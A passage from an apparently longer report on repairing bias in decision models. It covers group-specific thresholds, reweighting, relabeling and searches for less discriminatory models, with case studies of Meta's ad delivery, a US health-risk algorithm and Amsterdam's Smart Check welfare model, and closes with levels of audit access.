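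With finely graded scores, the lender could set each group's threshold to reach almost any true positive rate, so equal opportunity would not require a lottery. Equalized odds often still would, because both the true and false positive rates must match across groups, and the groups' ROC curves may cross only at a point where decisions are poor, or not at all. The lender can reach points below a group's curve by choosing at random between two thresholds, but its decisions about that group are then worse than the scores allow. Because the rates must match, no group's true positive rate can be higher than the lowest curve allows at a given false positive rate.

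The method should work best when the model ranks people equally well in every group but scores one group higher overall. Lotfinia and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their chest X-ray models, where a shared threshold produced more false alarms for some racial groups. If the groups' ROC curves nearly coincide, separate thresholds can make both the false-positive and false-negative rates similar across groups without randomizing any decisions.

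### What the repair does to the lender's applicants

The lender can equalize the two groups' true positive rates by approving about 340 of the 500 people in group B's low band, of whom about 136 will repay and 204 will default. It could instead equalize the rates by refusing 244 of the 300 people in group A's medium band.

| | Now | Approve more of B | Approve less of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
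| Selection rate, A | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Selection rate, B | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| True positive rate, A | 89.2% | 89.2% | 66.1% |
| True positive rate, B | 66.1% | 89.2% | 66.1% |
| False positive rate, A | 53.8% | 53.8% | 25.7% |
| False positive rate, B | 26.8% | 76.7% | 26.8% |
| Approved loans that default, A | 17.5% | 17.5% | 12% |
| Approved loans that default, B | 22% | 37% | 22% |

If the lender approves more of group B, the 136 borrowers who repay clearly gain. The 204 who default get money they wanted, but also a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record. The other 160 people in group B's low band lose the lottery, although 64 of them would have repaid. In group A, the lender still refuses all 200 low-band applicants, 80 of whom would repay. They have the same score as the 340 people it accepts from group B, so the lender would find it hard to explain the difference to them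 by anything they did.

The lender also loses money. Suppose a default costs it as much as it earns on two repaid loans. Its total profit currently equals its earnings on 550 repaid loans. Approving more people in group B would cut this to 278, while approving fewer in group A would cut it only to 526. An optimizer using the lender's own costs would therefore refuse the 244 people in group A, 171 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in group B would get a loan they couldn't get before.

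Leveling down means equalizing a measure by making the better-off group worse off. In this example, it is the cheaper option whenever a default costs more than about 1.1 times the profit on a repaid loan. To avoid this result, a team has to penalize refusing reliable borrowers more heavily or forbid any fall in approvals.

Under equalized odds, with the same costs, the best solution leaves decisions for group B unchanged and gives group A the same two error rates as group B. The lender could do this by approving everyone in group A's high band, 52 people from its medium band and 7 from its low band. It would refuse 248 people with a repayment chance of 0.7 while lending to 7 with a chance of 0.4, only to raise group A's false positive rate to match group B's.

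Hardt and colleagues argue that their approach shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This is a good argument if the lender approves more of group B, because better data could save it much of the lost profit. If the lender instead approves fewer people in group A, it loses very little and the refused borrowers bear most of the harm, so it has almost no incentive to collect better data.

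A partial repair may be a better compromise. If the lender accepts a remaining gap of 5 percentage points in true positive rates, it needs to approve only about 267 people from group B's low band, of whom 160 default, compared with 204 defaults under a full repair.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The value of this repair depends on which of the three histories described earlier produced the lender's table. If group B's records overstate defaults, 52% of its low band would really repay, rather than the recorded 40%. About 177 of the 340 new borrowers would then repay and 163 would default, so the repair would do more good than the lender's figures indicate. It would also fall slightly short of its target, because the lender matched the recorded true positive rates and group B's real rate would be 87.7%.

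If the problem is poor measurement, the lottery causes avoidable defaults. A lender with rent records could instead approve only the 200 safer applicants in group B's low band. This would give group B about the same true positive rate as the lottery, with 60 new defaults instead of 204.

If the records are accurate and no better information exists, the 204 defaults are real. Whether the repair is worth them then depends on how much a default harms the borrower. The repair is much easier to justify for a small store credit line than for a mortgage.

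The lender can't use the method to determine which of these cases it is in. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to any test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes.

### Comparing post-processing with other methods

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested researchers' long-held assumption that such a simple correction must be inferior to building fairness into training. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million people. They combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, some of which alter the data and others the training, and trained 50 versions of each combination. Most of the tasks used US census surveys to predict outcomes such as income, employment or health insurance, with race as the protected attribute.

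Earlier comparisons had two flaws. They often required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave a gap, and they compared methods built on models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that allows a gap of any chosen size. To measure how good each model's scores were, they also "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that made it most accurate, regardless of fairness. They then took the model with the most accurate scores, adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of different sizes, and compared the results with all the original models on new data.

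In every test, the adjusted model matched or beat the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Post-processing is also simple and takes little computation, whereas one of the rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

The result agrees with a proof by Hardt and colleagues that if a model's scores are the best possible predictions from a person's features and group, an optimal decision rule satisfying equalized odds can be built from the score and the group alone. Nearly optimal scores give a nearly optimal rule. Modern methods probably produce scores close enough to optimal on tabular data for this to apply.

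Hardt helped to invent the method being tested, but the code and detailed results are public, and the design seems fair. In three of the five main census tasks, the model with the most accurate scores had been trained with one of the other fairness methods, so those methods are still worth trying for getting better scores. The finding may not extend to images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. They measured success by equalized odds, and acknowledge that some researchers would use error rates to diagnose a problem without trying to equalize them. The method also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and an organization may not have that information or be allowed to use it.

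### Closed language models and unknown groups

An employer using a commercial language model usually can't retrain it or edit its activations, but can still adjust its outputs. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a way to do this without knowing the person's group at decision time. They prompt the model to predict an outcome, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then to predict the person's race given each possible outcome. They record the probabilities the model assigns to the answer choices, not just its final answers. A small separate classifier, fitted to labeled examples, turns these probabilities into a decision that meets the chosen fairness target.

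In tests on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open-weight models, the method generally gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than making no correction. It was especially useful when data was scarce. On the Adult census data, it beat classifiers trained directly on the table when there were fewer than 1,000 labeled examples. It stopped improving as the data grew, and those classifiers overtook it.

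The employer still needs past cases with known outcomes and groups to fit the small classifier. It also needs the model's probabilities, which some developers hide. Xian and colleagues suggest estimating them by asking the same question many times or having the model state its confidence, but their main tests didn't rely on either method. Predictions of a person's group can also be inaccurate. On the COMPAS data, a classifier using the model's probabilities identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and including its predictions didn't improve the results.

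Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, avoid guessing the group by scoring each person twice, once as a member of each group, and using the average:

new score = ½ × [f(x, group A) + f(x, group B)]

where x stands for the person's other features. If a model gives an applicant 0.72 as a member of group A and 0.64 as a member of group B, the applicant gets 0.68 whichever group they belong to. In nine combinations of datasets and models, this reduced the difference in selection rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original.

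Averaging removes only the direct effect of the group column. The lender's model that doesn't use group but gives higher scores for long employment would produce the same score whichever group was entered, so averaging would change nothing. Two of the three datasets are also weak evidence. Cruz and Hardt refused to use COMPAS because of problems in how the data was gathered, and criticized the German Credit data as too small and old, with 1,000 cases from 1973–75 and no reliable record of sex. Still, the method is a sensible correction for a model that uses the protected attribute, and it applies the same formula to everyone.

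### The law on separate cut-offs

With separate thresholds, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. Under US law, this is disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to reduce a disparate impact.

Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which many state employment offices in the 1980s reported results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within an applicant's own racial group. Two people with the same raw score could therefore get different percentiles.

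The section has no exception for good intentions or business need. The Supreme Court drew on it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. The Court reasoned that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it ordinarily can't take the larger step of throwing the test out to change the racial outcome.

Title VII doesn't define an employment-related test. The pymetrics games would probably qualify, but a model that ranks résumés is less certain to. Even if such a model doesn't qualify, separate cut-offs for its scores could violate Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment.

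Lending law leads to much the same result. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. Its regulations let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age doesn't count against applicants 62 or older, but they make no such allowance for race or sex. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about race or sex. Special credit programs offered a limited way to take race and sex into account until the CFPB's April 2026 rule ended this.

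If A and B were racial groups, approving 340 low-band applicants from group B alone would almost certainly be illegal in the United States. Estimating race first, as in Xian and colleagues' method, probably wouldn't help, because the lender would still be acting on race. The averaging method is safer because a person's actual group has no effect on the result. The lender could also lower the threshold for everyone, but with only three bands that would mean approving all 2,000 applicants, of whom 670 would default.

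### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has adjusted scores on a large scale under a legal settlement. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company over how Facebook's algorithms chose who saw housing ads. The complaint alleged that the algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty, and to build what became the Variance Reduction System. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

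Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Whenever Meta can show a user an ad, it holds an auction, which the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to click the ad or take some other step the advertiser wants. If the model predicts fewer clicks from Black users, the ad loses more of the auctions to be shown to them, even if the advertiser never asked for this.

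The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid and leaves that prediction unchanged. As an ad runs, the system compares the demographics of its views with those of its eligible audience. This audience is the users who fit the advertiser's criteria, weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If men and women should each get 50% of views, but men get 40% and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men.

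Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. The part of the system that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, and has learned from past data whether raising or lowering the bid is likely to reduce the variance. This is less direct than setting a separate threshold for each race, although the summary may well contain proxies for race or sex.

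The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must stay below a given variance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, checks the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met every target between May and August 2024:

| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300+ views | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 views | Result |
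| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, hair care and university courses. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. In all 18 pairs used to measure racial variance, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the system brought it below 5%. They had to estimate the demographic target from the average delivery of the corrected ads, which may make those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they were. But the raw figures also changed. Black users received 60–65% of the views of the hair-product ad without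 the system and 43–44% with it.

On average, the system also made ads reach 9.8% fewer users for the same budget and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less, which is leveling down. The test ads had budgets of only $20 over one day, so the figures may not apply to big campaigns. These losses also seem avoidable, because Imana and colleagues found that an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

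Part of the problem is that the targets count views rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The targets also treat an ad with a thousand views the same as one with a million. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could meet an 81% target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, which would exempt 79% of all views. They don't claim that Meta does this, but the targets would allow it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary of this research for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the system covers only race and gender, not disability, national origin or combinations such as race and gender together.

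When the parties agreed on the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties have extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets. Job and credit ads, which never had binding targets, give some idea of what may now happen with housing ads. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of the views, much closer to the result with no correction than to the result when the ad was labeled as a housing ad.

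## Retraining with different data or a different target

Separate thresholds can't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. The team has to retrain it, ideally with a better label. If none exists, the team can change how much each past case counts in training, or train many models and choose one with a smaller gap between groups.

### A health score that predicted costs

Many US health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This is expensive, so they use commercial models to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used models, with data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who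 scored above the 97th percentile for its program, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The model did not use race, and its scores were well calibrated to its label, each patient's medical costs in the following year. At the median score, those costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found little wrong.

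However, the program was meant for people with the greatest medical needs. The researchers also had diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

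The reason was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because costs don't reflect treatment that patients needed but never received, an accurate prediction of costs makes Black patients look healthier than they are.

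To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital couldn't use this procedure to select patients, because it relies on knowing how ill people turned out to be.

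A hospital could repair its model by changing the label the model is trained to predict. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, without using race, and tested them on patients left out of the training data.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
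| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then included fewer of the expensive patients and more of the sick ones, as the program needed. Doctors' judgment had made much less difference, since Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

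The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and costs. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

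This is probably the clearest success among the repairs described so far, and it didn't require interpreting the model's weights. The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and label, and records of what later happened to the patients, which is much more than most outside auditors have. The 84% figure comes from past records. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still planning to include the improvements in a future version, so the figure doesn't show how many more Black patients received help.

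### Reweighting the cases in Amsterdam

The hospital had a better label in its own records, but many organizations have only their staff's past judgments. Amsterdam was in this position in 2019, when it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

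The city deliberately chose a readable model, an explainable boosting machine. It adds up a contribution from each feature, and people can plot how that contribution changes with the feature's value. Smart Check had 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

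Before using the model on real decisions, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

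| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row supports the opposite conclusion from the others, since a flag was more likely to be correct for a non-Dutch applicant. As in the COMPAS dispute, the base rates differ. The table implies that investigators judged 47% of Dutch cases and 60% of non-Dutch cases worth investigating. The city chose to equalize the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

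The city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among applications that investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from applicants with a Western nationality and less to those from applicants with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications not worth investigating.

A standard formula for the weights, from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders's *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012), is

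weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

In the lender's records, a repaid loan would count as 0.90 of a case in group A and 1.13 in group B, and a default as 1.29 in group A and 0.82 in group B. The weighted repayment rate would then be 66.5% in both groups, so a feature that predicts repayment only by revealing the borrower's group would no longer help predict it.

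Features that predict repayment within each group remain useful after reweighting. If the lender retrained its model on the three score bands with these weights, their scores would move from 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 to about 0.43, 0.69 and 0.88. The lender would still approve the medium and high bands, so no decisions would change. Reweighting also assumes that the model shouldn't learn the difference in base rates. That makes sense if the records exaggerate one group's defaults, but if they are accurate, reweighting teaches the model false repayment rates.

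In Amsterdam, reweighting seemed to work. Afterward, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city told residents that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

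However, the gap in how often flags were wrong had already grown, as had the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Better predictions can narrow several gaps at once, as the rent records did for the lender, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing the conflict between measures as mathematically guaranteed.

### Why the repair failed in use

In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. In November the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

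One possible explanation is that the training data came from a different population. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Most of the training cases therefore involved people whom staff already had some reason to suspect. A model can learn to distinguish among these people without learning to find errors among ordinary applicants.

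A change of population can also reverse a gap that had been closed. The lender could equalize true positive rates at 89.2% by approving 68% of group B's low band. If it used the same rule in another city, where group B had the same mix of scores as group A, group B's true positive rate would be 96.5% and group A's would still be 89.2%. The correction would then create a gap in group B's favor.

This kind of overcorrection might explain the result for nationality, but not for sex. The city did not reweight by sex, and the retrained model still wrongly flagged more men in the earlier tests. Either something else changed between those tests and the pilot, or the difference was partly luck.

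The labels could have produced such a change. The city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating involved subjective judgment, which staff exercised in both the tests and the pilot. If they applied a stricter standard to some groups, or changed their standard over time, the measured error rates could change even if the model flagged the same people. Caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did worse in the pilot. This might be a coincidence, but it makes the labels harder to trust.

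The threshold was almost certainly too low for the new population, as Lighthouse Reports concludes from the large number of false positives. Raising it would have been easy and would have spared many people an investigation. But the low threshold mainly explains why the model flagged too many people overall, and it explains less well why the disadvantaged groups switched places.

The pilot was also small, with 1,600 applicants. Suppose half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a 22% higher rate. The test statistic used for hiring gaps would then be 1.77, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. Other plausible rates would put it above the cut-off, so chance remains a serious possible explanation for the difference between men and women. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis, so the starting point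 is somewhat uncertain too.

The best-supported explanation for the model's poor performance is that its training cases didn't match real applicants and that the threshold made the problem worse. The evidence doesn't establish why the gaps reversed. In a better pilot, staff would have judged a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without knowing which ones the model had flagged. The city could then have separated changes in the model's errors from changes in its staff's standards.

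Opacity was not the obstacle, because the city gave journalists several versions of the model, and they could make up an applicant and see how the score was calculated. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city also hired consultants, consulted academics and asked welfare recipients for their views. People can see how a readable model scores an applicant, but they still need reliable data on outcomes for new applicants to find out how often those scores are wrong.

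The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had opposed the project from the start, suggested that the city instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. This would change the target far more than any of the city's repairs, and an error would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

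### A repair that works in one hospital

Medical researchers have also found that a model's fairness on data from one source is a poor predictor of its fairness on data from another. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, using several retraining methods that discourage a model from relying on demographic shortcuts. These methods reduced the gaps between groups on new images from the same source as the training data, often with little loss of accuracy.

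The improvement did not reliably carry over to images from elsewhere. The model with the smallest gap in its original setting was often not the fairest in a new one. Models whose activations carried less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings, so a developer who doesn't know where a model will be used may do better to choose on that basis than by the smallest gap in the original setting.

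More recent work by Lotfinia and colleagues suggests that racial bias can differ greatly between hospitals. About twice as many of their chest X-ray models had significant racial gaps in false positive rates at one hospital as at the other. The study did not test repairs, so it doesn't show that a repair made at one hospital failed at another. But a hospital that relied on the other's test would have badly misjudged the racial gaps in its own false alarms.

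Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and how their doctors record diagnoses, and any of these can change the gap in a model's performance between groups of patients. A hospital that buys a repaired model should therefore test it on its own patients before using it. Small hospitals may have too few patients in some groups to test it well, and might need to pool results with similar hospitals.

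### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A team that retrains a model only once may, by chance, get a larger gap between groups than necessary. Training often involves random choices, and many models can be about equally accurate. Suppose one model wrongly refuses 40 reliable borrowers from group B and 10 from group A, while another wrongly refuses 25 from each. If they make the same number of other errors, their accuracy is identical, but the second treats group B better.

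In US law, such a model may be a less discriminatory alternative, which can defeat an employer's business-necessity defense. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines such an alternative as a model that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

They tested a simple search on the Adult census data:

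1. Train many models of the same type, changing the random seed or drawing a new random sample of the training cases each time.
2. Measure each model's gap in selection rates on a separate evaluation set.
3. Choose the model with the smallest gap.
4. Measure its gap again on a test set that played no part in the choice.

The fourth step matters because the best-scoring of 100 models was probably lucky, and some of its advantage will disappear on new data. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 candidates. Utility is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. A random forest combines many decision trees.

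| Model and search | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |

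All four searches reduced the gap, and the two that used random forests also improved utility. But the reductions are small and would do little for a lender with a 30-point gap. On the German Credit data, where the sample is small and the original gap was already narrow, none of the searches produced a significant reduction. The searches covered only models close to the original, and a search that rewarded smaller gaps during training might reduce the gap further.

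The search also did not always find the best candidate. With random forests, the chosen model had the smallest gap on the test set only about a third of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should hesitate to punish a company for considering and rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. This seems fair when the company recorded how it made its choice, but not when it saw before deployment that another model had a clearly smaller gap and ignored it.

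By contrast, someone suing a company can too easily find a model that looks better after the fact. For example, a rule could approve only those people in the old training data who repaid, plus everyone who applied after the original model went into use. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for the next applicant. No performance threshold on existing data can exclude every such rule, so a court also has to ask whether the proposed model is likely to work on new people, for instance by checking that it is no more complicated than the original.

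The company can't simply measure the alternative's accuracy on recent applicants either, because it doesn't know whether those it refused would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether an alternative exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, so a model that narrows the gap by predicting less accurately for group A would not count. The test starts from the assumption that no alternative exists, so failing to find one in a small sample is weak evidence that the company's model is the best available.

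Companies sometimes argue that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this must be true. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a model with no gap and at least the same utility can exist whenever the original model's utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome, BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates, and λ is the weight on false positives.

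For the lender, a perfect model would approve 740 people in group A and 590 in group B. When λ is 1, the way to close that gap with the least loss of utility is to refuse 150 reliable borrowers in group A. This lowers the true positive rate by 150/1,330, or 0.113, so U* is 0.887. The lender's utility is only 0.416, which is its overall true positive rate of 0.789 minus its false positive rate of 0.373. This is far below U*, so the lender's accuracy is far too low to make a gap mathematically necessary.

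The lender may still be unable to find a model with no gap, because the calculation allows any pattern of decisions, including ones that require knowing in advance who will repay. A lender that has only the three score bands can't identify the reliable borrowers in the low band.

Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the exact least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case efficiently. But they also found an efficient method that gets as close to the optimum as desired, assuming complete information about the population. A trivial difference in selection rates would hardly matter legally, so a company would have a weak defense if it objected that finding the exact optimum is too much work.

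### When the old decisions are the only label

A search for alternative models usually leaves the label unchanged. If that label is a biased human decision, the most accurate models will be those that best reproduce the bias. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried to prevent this by limiting the model's inputs. They replaced an application's text with answers to questions that experts considered relevant.

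Researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. For the experiment, they treated these scores as correct, then added a known bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same average, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores and checked which applicants the models put in the top 20%.

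The usual approach turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text. Isley and colleagues deliberately left gender out of the inputs, but a classifier could still identify it from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. They proved that the resulting bias in a model's predictions is

bias = baseline bias + 2b × (change in the estimated probability of being male)

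where the last term measures how much that probability changes when someone swaps the gender cues in an application. It was 0.91 for these embeddings. With b at 1, the model should therefore gain a bias of 1.82 points toward men. The baseline was 0.64 points in women's favor, which leaves a bias of about 1.2 points toward men. When b reached 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20%.

As an alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 criteria on areas such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Language models scored every application on these criteria, and the researchers trained a simple model on the scores. The AUC for predicting gender fell to 0.617. Swapping gender cues had almost no effect on the predictions, and the rubric model selected the best-qualified and most gender-balanced class of the methods tested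 at every level of b.

Removing gender from the original documents worked less well. After the researchers had neutralized names, pronouns and other obvious cues, a classifier could still identify gender with an AUC of 0.813. Making every number in the embeddings uncorrelated with gender moved each group's share of those selected closer to its share of the applicants. This penalized women, who were better qualified on average.

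Averaging each applicant's predictions as a man and as a woman removed the embedding model's baseline preference for women, so the model selected fewer women and a weaker class. That preference had partly made up for relevant qualifications that the embeddings didn't capture. Once the researchers accounted for the rubric, the original admissions scores showed no significant difference between men and women. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing information of this kind, and not only biased hiring records, could have produced Amazon's penalty for the word "women's".

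Their results also show that a team can choose the wrong model if it tests on the biased label. A model using both the embeddings and the rubric predicted the altered scores more accurately than one using the rubric alone. But the rubric-only model was more accurate on the original scores, because the embeddings had mainly helped the other model reproduce the bias. In real use, a team has only the altered scores, so using the rubric alone would look like a loss of accuracy.

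The researchers designed the rubric around what admissions officers look for, then used those officers' scores as the truth, which gives the rubric an advantage in this experiment. Real evaluations may miss qualities that neither the officers nor the rubric consider. Writing a good rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and the study covers only one program.

A rubric is least helpful when the bias concerns a factor it includes. If past officers undervalued public service, and women do more of it, a model trained on their scores will learn to give public service too little weight. The researchers tested a similar case by adding points for applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still selected a more gender-balanced class than the embedding model, but the quality of its class fell as the bonus grew, because the model could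 not learn from the biased scores how much those majors should count.

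## What an audit can establish when the model cannot be read

An organization that has repaired its model may still have to convince a regulator, a court or its customers that the repair worked. They will usually want an outside auditor to check, and what the auditor can confirm depends on what the organization lets the auditor see.

### Five levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's answers. An auditor can't try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Queries also can't separate the parts of a system, such as a model and a filter applied to its output. The paper recommends giving auditors white-box access and what it calls outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

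For an audit of bias, it helps to distinguish five levels:

| What the auditor has | A claim the auditor can support | A claim the auditor can't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published statistics | Women's reported selection rate is at least four-fifths of men's | No single position has a larger gap |
| Queries | Changing the name changes 2% of decisions on these applications | The model refuses more reliable borrowers in one group |
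| Queries and real outcomes | The model refuses more of group B's recorded repayers than of group A's | The repayment records are accurate |
| Model internals | Removing information about sex from the activations changes some decisions | The model's use of that information is unjustified |
| Training records | The label was managers' ratings, and managers rated women lower | The trained model marks women down |

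Published figures can be correct and still mislead, as the pooled pymetrics figures did by hiding gaps at individual positions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under review. It also argues that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the system answering the queries is the one in use, and owners may present a misleading picture of their models.

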